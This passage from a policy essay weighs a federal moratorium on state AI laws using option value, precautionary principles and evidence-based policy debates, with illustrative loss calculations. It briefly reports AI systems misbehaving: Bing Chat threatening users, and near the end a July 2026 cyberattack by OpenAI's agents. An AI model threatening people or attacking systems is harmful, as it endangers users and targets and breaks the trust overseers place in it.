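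In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a research institute, apply this reasoning to the moratorium. They think regulating the most advanced AI should mainly be a federal job, but that Congress should first see which state laws prove needlessly burdensome and then preempt those. In the land example, barring the states from regulating is like building on the land, and leaving them free to regulate is like keeping it wild. The comparison works only if a federal bar is harder to undo than the laws that states would pass without one.

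Keeping the power to act is valuable only if the states also use what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a series of decisions is not automatically an option in the economic sense. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision still to make. A legislature gains nothing by waiting for evidence if it would pass the same bill regardless.

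### When learning is a reason for less caution

People sometimes use option value to argue for legislating now to restrict a technology until scientists know more about it. Economists support this argument only under certain conditions.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) imagined a good that may prove toxic. The damage depends on how much people consume over two periods, and scientists learn more about the toxicity between the first and the second. Better science has two opposite effects on how much people should consume in the first period. It gives them a reason to consume more, because they can adjust once the results are in. But it also makes their later consumption depend on those results, which makes the future more uncertain and gives cautious people a reason to consume less at first.

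The balance between these effects depends on people's attitude to risk. Relative risk aversion is a standard measure of how much people dislike gambles in proportion to their wealth. In the simplest case that Gollier and colleagues consider, the prospect of better science justifies more early caution only if this measure is below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with the measure at 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reduce the accumulated stock of the toxic good faster than it decayed. With the measure at 2 and no such constraint, better information increased consumption.

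Irreversibility doesn't always favour the stricter rule, because protective measures can be irreversible too. A company that buys pollution equipment cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible.

How people learn about harms also matters. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns about the risks over time and found that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose that in each period an AI system brings benefits worth 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4. Suppose also that the second period counts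 for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt the system if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If full use reveals the truth and the planner can then withdraw the system, that threshold rises to about 39% in Gans's model. If nobody can withdraw it, immediate full adoption is best only below about 15%.

Gans's argument is a good reason not to restrict AI early, but it is also a reason to keep state power. Fast adoption is safer when somebody can stop a harmful use, and a state that is free to legislate can do that. Gans himself lists policies that limit harm after it occurs among the natural partners to faster adoption. Someone enthusiastic about AI could therefore want the states to keep their power but leave it unused for now.

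*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Its best policy is a cap on how fast a technology may spread, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. That policy depends on one regulator with an overall view, so fifty legislatures acting separately fit it poorly. A ten-year bar on state law also fits it poorly, because the bar's terms would stay the same whatever people learned.

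### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration only, that there is a 20% chance that a new AI harm costing $100 billion appears within ten years, and a 70% chance that Congress will not have acted by the time it does. Suppose also that if Congress has not acted, a state that is free to legislate prevents 30% of the loss.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
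| Keeping state power | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × $100bn | $4.2bn |
| A detailed rule written now, with no later response | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × $100bn | $0.84bn |
| A disclosure rule written now, in addition to state power | 0.2 × 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.3) × $100bn | $1.4bn |

The detailed rule does badly because its authors are guessing which harm will appear. It has a 10% chance of fitting that harm, and if it fits, it prevents 60% of the loss. It would need a 50% chance of fitting to match a later response that prevents 30%. The disclosure rule prevents no loss directly, but it gives officials information that lets their later response prevent 40% of the loss instead of 30%.

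A state can pass the detailed rule now and keep the power to respond later if the rule doesn't fit. Doing both prevents an expected loss of $4.62 billion, only $0.42 billion more than keeping the power alone, and companies bear the rule's costs even in the 80% of cases where no harm appears. The rule adds more when someone has already described the harm. If it had an even chance of fitting, it would add $2.1 billion.

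*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call option value. One is the value of learning once the choice is open, and the other is the net value of keeping it open. To get the second from the $4.2 billion, we have to subtract the costs of leaving the states free to act. These include compliance with differing rules, laws passed in response to false alarms, and investments that companies put off. If these costs exceeded $4.2 billion over the decade, or about $420 million a year, the moratorium would be the better policy on these figures.

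The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the result at two illustrative costs of leaving the states free. At $2 billion, keeping state power is worthwhile unless an input falls below the figure shown. At $10 billion, it is worthwhile only if an input rises above the figure shown.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even at a cost of $2bn | Break-even at a cost of $10bn |
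|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| Probability that Congress has not acted | 0.7 | 0.33 | None, even at 1 |
| Share of the loss that a state prevents | 30% | 14% | 71% |
| Size of the harm | $100bn | $48bn | $238bn |

The share of harm that a state prevents is probably the weakest input. It should include only harm that laws still in force under the moratorium would not prevent. If generally applicable law would have prevented half of the 30% anyway, keeping state power is worth $2.1 billion. Frazier and Thierer expect general law to prevent much of the harm, so they could accept every probability in the example and still reject the conclusion.

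A supporter of state power can reply by assuming a larger harm. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss would raise the value from $4.2 billion to $21 billion. But one state seems unlikely to be able to prevent 30% of a loss that size. If it could prevent only 3%, the value would fall to $2.1 billion.

Having more states makes it likelier that at least one responds well, but also that at least one passes a seriously damaging rule. If each of fifty states independently had a 2% chance of passing such a rule, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. Real states copy each other, so neither chance would rise that quickly. Having many states is most harmful where one state's rule binds everyone. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, argues that rules on training have this effect because companies do not train a separate model for each state. In that case, one state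 that regulates early can end the waiting for all of them.

### How much the length of a bar matters

If the risk is constant, a 20% chance of harm over ten years works out to about 2.2% a year, or about 6.5% over three years. A three-year bar would therefore forfeit about $1.36 billion instead of $4.2 billion. A five-year bar would forfeit about $2.2 billion, and a twelve-month pause less than half a billion. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because a state could still reduce some of the damage once the bar ended.

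The risk from AI may well rise as models improve. If it started at zero and rose steadily, with the same 20% total over the decade, a three-year bar would forfeit only about $0.4 billion and a five-year bar about $1.1 billion. Rapid progress is therefore a strong objection to a long bar but a weaker one to a short bar imposed early. With rising risk, the same three-year bar would cost more if it began in 2032.

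Frazier's model bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies train and distribute AI models, but would let them regulate how people use them. Weinberg, who opposes any bar, writes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that a federal draft called the Great American AI Act also has a three-year term. The loss estimates assume that the bar ends on schedule. The Internet Tax Freedom Act began as a three-year ban, but Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. If a three-year bar on state AI laws had a 50% chance of being extended to ten years, the expected loss would be about $2.8 billion, more than for a five-year bar that ended on time.

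### Rinehart's reply

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has used option value on both sides of this dispute. In *The Value of Waiting* (February 2025), he argued that regulators can either act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so a new law should do enough good to make up for the flexibility lost by passing it. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) makes a similar case about legislation in general, on the grounds that the cost of making a law cannot be recovered if the law proves useless.

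Rinehart applied the point to bills in Texas and Virginia in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*. The Texas bill required reports and impact assessments, which companies would have to update after any substantial modification of a model. The most advanced models could have needed updates almost every month. He preferred to fill gaps in existing consumer protection and discrimination law. Virginia's governor later vetoed the Virginia bill, and Texas passed a much narrower one.

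This is a good argument against legislating now, but it depends on the states being able to legislate when they need to, which the moratorium would have prevented. In *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (Exformation, June 2025), Rinehart called the loss of options the strongest argument he had heard against the proposal. He replied that a legislator's option to regulate "often appears as a drag on investment" because companies do not know which rules they will face, and that a moratorium would give them certainty for a fixed time.

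The reply follows from the same economics. A company about to spend money it cannot recover also gains by waiting for news, as the planner does. If that news includes what fifty legislatures will do, some companies will postpone products that would have been worth making. The loss from these delays is a cost of keeping state power. It reduces the $4.2 billion but doesn't show that the states' option is worthless, and Rinehart doesn't estimate how large the loss is.

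A bar would also provide less certainty than he suggests. Companies would still face new federal rules and lawsuits under general law, and the bar itself would end. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government may regulate harshly and badly once a danger becomes obvious. An investor in a fifteen-year project might prefer modest state rules now to the risk of that reaction in year six.

Rinehart thought a ten-year bar was probably too long and said he would be "perfectly content" with five years, which would give Congress time to study AI and write a good law. He also expected a bar to make Congress more likely to act because, he argued, members can now avoid hard decisions by pointing to state laws as evidence that the system is working. If he is right, the 0.7 probability that Congress has not acted would be lower with a bar than without one.

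Barring the states would have to make Congress much more likely to act to prevent as much loss as leaving them free. Suppose that a federal law would prevent 60% of the loss and a state's response 30%. With the states free, the expected share prevented is 39%, of which 18 points come from the 30% chance that Congress acts and 21 points from the states when it doesn't. With the states barred, Congress would need a 65% chance of acting to do as well, more than double the 30% in the example. If a federal law were no better than a state's, Congress would have to be certain to act.

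A bar could also have the opposite effect, because companies that want relief from state laws have to offer Congress something in return, such as support for a federal standard, and a bar would give them that relief before they offered anything. Rinehart says that five years would let Congress work "without the pressure of competing state laws", so he regards those laws both as a pressure on Congress and as an excuse for it to do nothing. Both may be true of different members of Congress, but they change the 0.7 in opposite directions.

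### Which is harder to undo

Repealing a federal bar on state AI laws takes another federal law. Outside a budget bill, that would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, more than the moratorium needed. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and they conclude that Congress would be unlikely either to reverse a broad bar or to follow it soon with substantial AI legislation. An expiry date limits this problem, since the bar then ends unless Congress renews it.

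State laws are hard to remove too. Frazier says that laws tend to stay on the books unless they contain an expiry date. He regards California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers, as an outlier because it requires regular review of its definitions. He also warns that early rules can entrench the large companies best able to comply with them. Repealing those rules after five years would not restore the competition lost in the meantime.

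The weak point in the case for state power is that its supporters also rely on Congress to correct bad state laws. If Congress is too gridlocked to lift a bar on state laws, it may also be too gridlocked to preempt a harmful law in California. Winter and Bullock concede that Congress would find it hard to correct state laws repeatedly. They answer that Congress usually preempts state law as part of a larger bill that also sets a federal rule, so it need not pass a separate bill for each mistake.

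The states still have one advantage: a state can change its own law without waiting for Congress. Colorado's legislature postponed its AI act in August 2025, before the act took effect, but no state could have postponed the federal moratorium. A long federal bar is therefore harder to reverse than a typical state law. The difference is small if the bar lasts three years and ends on schedule, and a state rule that changes how companies train models for the whole country may be harder to reverse than a federal bar.

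### Too early and too late

The argument so far assumes that a state can still do something useful once the harm is clear. The British scholar David Collingridge questioned that assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology early on, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

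Both sides can use this dilemma. Rinehart argues for waiting because so little is known early on, while the legislators who wanted to act before AI followed the same path as social media worried about how much would be hard to change later. In the example, suppose that dependence on AI reduced the share of the loss a state could prevent from 30% to 10%. Keeping state power would then be worth $1.4 billion instead of $4.2 billion, and a detailed rule written now would need only a one-in-six chance of fitting the harm to match the later response, instead of one in two. The dilemma therefore weakens the case for keeping state power in reserve and strengthens the case for legislating now.

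Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For legislation, this favours broad duties over exact ones. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats imprecision as a kind of flexibility and concludes that the less precise a law is, the less reason there is to delay it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, shows how quickly a precise rule can become outdated. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, as Winter and Bullock recount, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, and changing the threshold would have taken a new bill.

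Disclosure rules suit the dilemma best, since they are useful across many possible harms and put few limits on the technology. But they are worth the $1.4 billion in the example only if somebody uses the information. Winter and Bullock warn that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to share information, so a state that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late. They also doubt that most states could handle confidential reports from AI companies securely. They want states to require companies to publish their safety policies, as a substitute for a national rule, and a federal agency to collect sensitive test results.

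## How the argument relates to the precautionary principle

Critics of early AI laws often accuse the people who write them of following the precautionary principle, a family of rules for activities that may be dangerous when scientists are not yet sure. The mildest versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while the strictest would keep a product off the market until its maker had shown it to be safe. The case for passing AI laws now depends on at least a mild version. Preserving states' power to pass such laws requires less precaution than any strict version does, so an objection that defeats the strict versions may not apply to it.

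### The main versions

The precautionary principle developed largely in response to hazards such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, officials often disregarded possible dangers because the cause of the harm was unproven, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Germany adopted the principle in its environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents included some form of it.

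The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. A government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much still complies. Principle 15 doesn't specify the measures or assign a burden of proof, so a government that wants to act presumably still has to show that the threat is real.

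In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stricter version of the principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", whether or not the harm would be serious. It requires "precautionary measures" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof". Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, object that the wording does not specify who must pay for the precautions or what counts as a threat. This vagueness would matter a great deal for AI, because almost any general-purpose model raises some threat of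 harm to somebody.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, rejects the strict version but proposed two narrower ones in a 2006 article, Irreversible and Catastrophic. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm could not be undone and officials do not know its size and likelihood. It calls for paying for an option to prevent the harm later. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a catastrophe is possible, and it calls for special precautions against the worst case. Both versions require officials to identify a threat of the right kind and weigh the cost of the precaution, rather than requiring a company to prove that its product is safe.

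Sunstein returned to catastrophes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. One rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not mean giving up very large gains.

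None of these texts binds a state legislature on AI. Congress has written precaution into some statutes without calling it that, as in the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety". But in 2002, the White House official in charge of regulatory review compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn.

### What each conclusion needs

Preserving state authority does not by itself restrict any product, so until the states use that authority, a company can release any model without proving anything to them. A supporter of the Wingspread Statement would think this far too little. The argument is also weaker than Principle 15, which is about taking protective measures, not just keeping the ability to take them. It comes closest to Sunstein's version of the principle for irreversible harm, because the power to legislate later is the kind of option he describes, and keeping that option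 means accepting the drawbacks of leaving the states free.

Opponents of the moratorium placed the burden of proof on Congress. They thought Congress should have a good reason before it displaces state law, much as courts presume that a federal statute does not override the states' traditional powers. A person can hold that view and still think AI companies should be free to sell what they like until someone shows that it does harm.

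Some laws need a stronger version of the precautionary principle than others to justify passing them now. A duty to publish test results costs companies little enough that Principle 15 might support it. Requiring a company to obtain a licence before it releases a model puts the burden of proof on the company, and justifying that takes either a principle close to the Wingspread Statement or a credible risk of catastrophe.

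| Version | Keeping state power | A reporting law now | A licence or ban now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Compatible, and asks for less | Supported if the threat is serious and the law cost-effective | Supported only if so strict a measure is cost-effective |
| Wingspread | Not enough by itself | Probably not enough, since the company need not prove safety | Supported |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Supported if the option is worth its price | Supported if it improves the later response | Supported only if waiting would lose the chance to prevent the harm |
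| Sunstein, catastrophic harm | Compatible, but too little if waiting is imprudent | Supported if it makes catastrophe less likely | Supported only if the catastrophe is credible and the lost benefits are bearable |

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argued for legislating now on precautionary grounds in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He was responding to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They hold that the government should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that this rule would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments have long acted on dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change. He argued for maximin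 (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad), rejected a wait-and-see approach, and called California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

Tokson relies partly on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or an equivalent outcome, at 10% or more. In a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least that probability, depending on how the question was worded. Only the top of that range is a majority, but even 38% is high enough for Tokson's purpose. He also concedes that a regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that it would probably prevent more benefit than harm.

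Maximin does not help with the harms Furlong had in mind. A legislator using it has to compare the worst outcomes of different policies, which is impossible if no one has described those outcomes. Sunstein calls this condition ignorance and distinguishes it from Knightian uncertainty, where the outcomes are known. Tokson's argument applies to the loss of human control over AI, which researchers have described at length, but it cannot justify a law against a harm no one has imagined.

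Some decision theorists have tried to include unimagined outcomes in the calculation. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) groups all unlisted possibilities together and gives them a weight, μ. Let δ be the cautious option's smallest advantage if something unlisted happened, and let G be the bolder option's weighted advantage across the listed outcomes. Caution is the better choice if μδ is greater than G. For example, if G is 10 and δ is 200, this condition holds when μ is greater than 0.05.

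For the moratorium, G is roughly what companies and their customers would gain from being free of state AI laws, and δ is how much better the country would cope with a surprise if the states were free to respond. The formula supports keeping state power only if δ is positive. It would be positive if states usually responded sensibly, because the country would then have their responses in addition to general law, but a legislature that panicked could make it negative. The disagreement is therefore about how well state legislatures would respond to surprises from AI.

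State officials have shown little interest in strict versions of the precautionary principle. The committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied usually described AI as unavoidable and its dangers as manageable through regulation. They hardly discussed slowing or refusing its adoption, and people from industry had a disproportionate say in the committees' work. The reports are poor evidence of what every legislature will do, but they give no sign that states free to regulate AI would generally ask companies to prove their products safe.

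### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the strict version is that nobody can follow it. Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that it "leads in no direction at all", because every course, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A ban on a genetically modified crop protects people from the crop's unknown effects but may leave others hungry. A principle that forbids anything that risks harm would therefore forbid both the crop and the ban.

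Sunstein suspects that people find the precautionary principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They dread losses more than they regret missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and pay too little attention to the side effects of regulation. For example, a voter can picture a teenager harmed by a chatbot much more easily than a patient who dies because a rule delayed an AI system that would have found the tumour.

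The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection in detail in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He starts from the critics' dilemma that a weak version of the principle is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and a strong version contradicts itself. His own account begins with the requirement that nobody facing a serious threat should use a decision rule that uncertainty can paralyse.

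That rule is not trivial, because some people come close to breaking it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". AI models change every few months, so a government that followed this advice might wait indefinitely.

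Steel then treats each version of the principle as a combination of a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution, all of which can vary from case to case. A version can justify a precaution only if it is consistent, meaning that the same harm and evidence conditions do not also count against that precaution. The second test, efficiency, is that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first. Together, the two tests make up Steel's account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is.

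Under one version of the precautionary principle, any activity that might possibly cause serious harm should be banned. Advanced AI might possibly cause serious harm, but so might banning it, for instance by delaying a medicine. This version rules out the ban it was meant to justify, so it fails the test. Another version might require scientific evidence of how the harm could happen, and the precaution might be a duty to test for the harm and report the results. The break-ins of 2026 supply such evidence for cyberattacks. Reporting costs money and may expose trade secrets, but no comparable evidence suggests that it would cause serious harm, so this version passes. If reporting and licensing would reduce the danger equally, reporting is preferable because it is more efficient. If only licensing would work, the case for it must depend on how plausible and severe the danger is.

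The argument for keeping state power also has to pass Steel's test, and its simplest form does not. In that form, states must stay free to regulate AI because it might do serious harm. But a state law might also do serious harm, by holding up a useful product or by weakening the country against China, as Speaker Johnson feared. Supporters of state power therefore need more than a possibility of harm. They can point to the times AI has surprised specialists and to incidents that have already happened, and then ask for equally good evidence that state laws endanger the country. Some of Johnson's evidence was classified, and anyone who has seen it and found it convincing could apply the same test and reject the argument.

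### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, who co-wrote the R Street guide to the moratorium, opposed precaution long before Congress debated AI. In his 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that regulation needs clear evidence of harm. His main complaint about precaution is that the losses it causes are invisible. When a product injures someone, there is a victim and perhaps a lawsuit, but people don't miss an invention that a rule prevented. Interest groups have since turned this view into a rival "innovation principle". *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) considers the two principles side by side in the debate over AI.

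Thierer's view has some historical support. Sunstein notes that scholars once applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly dated. Both technologies had frightening worst cases, and supporters of restricting them tended to discount the downsides of the restrictions.

But a system that waits for evidence of harm works well only if the harm is reversible, or if the person responsible can be found and can pay. A company that could be sued for the full damage has good reason to be careful, but it has less reason if the damage would exceed everything it owns, or if the victims could never trace it to one model among dozens. The people at Wingspread raised this problem when they complained that victims had to prove which product had hurt them. Thierer's default is therefore sensible for most software but poorly suited to the few AI systems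 that might help cause an epidemic.

It is also a default about products, so a state could follow it and still want the power to abandon it when there is evidence of harm. Thierer presumably wants federal preemption anyway because he shares Rinehart's worry about uncertain rules.

### What legislators can know

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives the fullest recent argument that legislators lack the knowledge to regulate new technology well. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much of the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among individuals, and that some of it does not exist until people face a choice. On this view, to regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, how much risk each person will accept, what each would trade for convenience, and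 how roads and weather differ from place to place. They could in principle collect the technical facts, but they could never collect the rest.

Dickinson applies this to the AI laws that states have already passed. A law against deceptive deepfakes in elections may protect some voters while suppressing a parody that would have persuaded others. He writes that no one knows whether the gain is larger than the loss, yet states have presumed "such knowledge" in passing these laws. He notes that after a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI today. He would leave new technology mainly to courts, which apply general law to events that have already happened.

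This is a serious objection to detailed rules written early. But the alcohol example also shows how much a legislature can do without the knowledge Dickinson says it lacks. States punish drunk driving and set a minimum drinking age, and neither law depends on knowing whether a daily glass of wine helps the heart. Sunstein makes the same point with numbers. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they cannot say where in that range the benefits fall. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion.

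Dickinson's own evidence gives reason to question his confidence in courts. His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law of the 1980s that penalises anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. As computers spread, prosecutors and employers could use those words against an employee who checked personal email at work. Lower courts disagreed for decades, until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. Dickinson rightly presents this as a warning about statutes written for one technology. But the trouble came from broad wording, which he otherwise prefers, and the courts took far longer to settle its meaning than the moratorium would have lasted.

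*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, starts from similar premises but reaches a more resigned conclusion. Howell argues that regulation built on managing known risks cannot prevent harm from outcomes nobody can foresee, so society must accept some harm while it learns. She wants rules for particular uses of AI instead of general ones, while Dickinson wants general law and few special rules of any kind. They agree that legislators know little about AI but disagree about what sort of law should follow, which suggests that legislators' lack of knowledge is not enough to decide the question.

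Neither Dickinson's argument nor Howell's defeats the case for keeping state power. Dickinson accepts that legal change is sometimes necessary, as long as it is "rare, modest, and general", and someone has to hold the power to make those changes. The society Howell describes can learn from harm only if some government is free to act on what it learns.

### Whether a federal bar is also a bet

Dickinson calls each new statute "a wager that our current understanding is sufficient to regulate the future". The moratorium would also have been a statute, so the same description applies to it. A member of Congress who voted for it on the merits had to judge that state AI laws would do more harm than good over ten years, and that judgement had to cover laws against dangers nobody could yet describe. It is at least as bold as the judgement behind a single state's deepfake law, because it covers every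 state and nearly every use of AI.

The moratorium also singled out one technology for special treatment, which is what Dickinson dislikes most in technology laws. He criticises a 1996 federal statute for giving online companies a protection against lawsuits that offline companies do not have, because the same conduct then falls under different rules depending on the technology used. The moratorium's bar on AI-specific state law would have been less lopsided, since general law might still have applied, but it would have forced courts to decide which software counted as an automated decision system.

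Hayek's argument can support either side. If knowledge is scattered, fifty legislatures will together know more about local conditions than Congress does, and they can try different rules. A follower of Hayek could answer that individuals and companies know even more, so barring states from regulating moves decisions closer to the people with the knowledge. That answer is persuasive when choices affect the people who make them, but weaker when a company's choice endangers strangers, because the company may know a lot about the risk and have little reason to reduce it.

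Supporters of the moratorium also used precautionary reasoning. Johnson argued that state laws might cost the country its lead over China, and that this danger was grave enough to act on before anyone could be sure. Tokson reasons the same way about extinction. If the possibility of disaster were enough to justify a policy, it would justify both barring state laws and allowing them, so each side needs evidence about how likely the disaster it fears is.

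Keeping state power is also a bet that the states will not do too much damage in the meantime. Every arrangement involves a bet, but the bets differ in how long they last, how easy they are to reverse, and whether the country learns anything while it waits.

### Laws whose purpose is to produce evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Later that year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers wrote in A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

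Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such demands can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers can count a model's openly prejudiced statements fairly easily, but its subtler biases and its effects on society are much harder to measure. A record of safety can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded. A government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect harms that nobody has measured or that have not yet happened.

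Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used the same demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain for drastic action. The paper prints these remarks beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invites readers to guess which is which. The comparison shows that people can abuse a call for evidence, but not that SB 1047's opponents did. Scientists with nothing to gain also ask for more data, and sometimes the feared harm turns out to be small.

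Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and the article did not disclose those ties. The five included a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. A later note said only that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserved to know about the ties, although they do not show that the argument was wrong.

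The two groups disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Bommasani and the other sixteen asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policy, and they favoured incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complained that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in either. Casper's group distinguishes rules about what a developer may do from rules about how the developer works and what it must record, and thinks governments can adopt the second kind at once. It lists fifteen goals for such rules and finds that the United States, the European Union, China and four other countries could do much more to meet them.

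Newsom's next step brought the positions closer. In the month of the veto, he asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) appeared on 17 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate voted on the moratorium. It took no position on any bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and called for "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that leave the next legislature better informed.

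They defined evidence much more broadly than Newsom's veto message might suggest. They said a legislature should consider observed harms, simulations, the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other technologies. They argued against waiting for harm to appear, because early choices about a technology tend to persist, as the early design of the internet did. They wanted companies to publish more about their data, safety practices, tests before release and the effects of their products. They also recommended legal protection for employees who report dangers and for outside researchers who test models.

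Of the proposals by Bommasani and colleagues, adverse event reporting best suits harms nobody has thought of. Companies or users would report serious incidents to a public body, as doctors report unexpected reactions to a drug. The law would not have to predict the incidents, but it would have to define them broadly enough to cover unfamiliar ones. Bommasani and colleagues expected existing regulators to be able to deal with some of the reported problems, and thought a review of those regulators' powers would show where new law was needed. A supporter of general law could accept much of this.

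Li and another contributor, Percy Liang, were among the five researchers with industry ties whom Casper and colleagues had named. Whether or not those ties shaped the California study, it recommended new duties for AI companies, though these were lighter than the testing and shutdown requirements of SB 1047. In an article in Science the same year, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors wrote more generally that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

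Rules of this kind satisfy Principle 15 and pass Steel's tests more easily than a licence does. They also meet part of Dickinson's objection, since a legislature that asks companies what has gone wrong is not claiming to know already. But they don't settle how much evidence would justify stricter rules. A government can keep commissioning studies indefinitely, and the companies that report to it can always ask for another. A legislature could address this by deciding in advance which findings would lead it to act and what it would then do. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors proposed something similar in 2024, a "blueprint" that matches policy responses to conditions in society, but Casper and colleagues found it too vague to use.

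The moratorium would have blocked most of this because, with few exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing documentation requirements aimed at AI. A member of Congress who voted for it, opposing state AI laws because nobody understood the risks, would have been voting to stop states from requiring companies to report those risks.

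## How a state can act against a harm that no law describes

The third premise is that states can respond usefully when an unfamiliar harm appears. A state attorney general can sue under generally applicable law after the harm occurs. A legislature can require AI companies to report what goes wrong, or pass a new law aimed at that harm. A cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested both lawsuits and reporting rules. The states' response to companion chatbots shows how long a new law takes.

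### The break-in at Hugging Face

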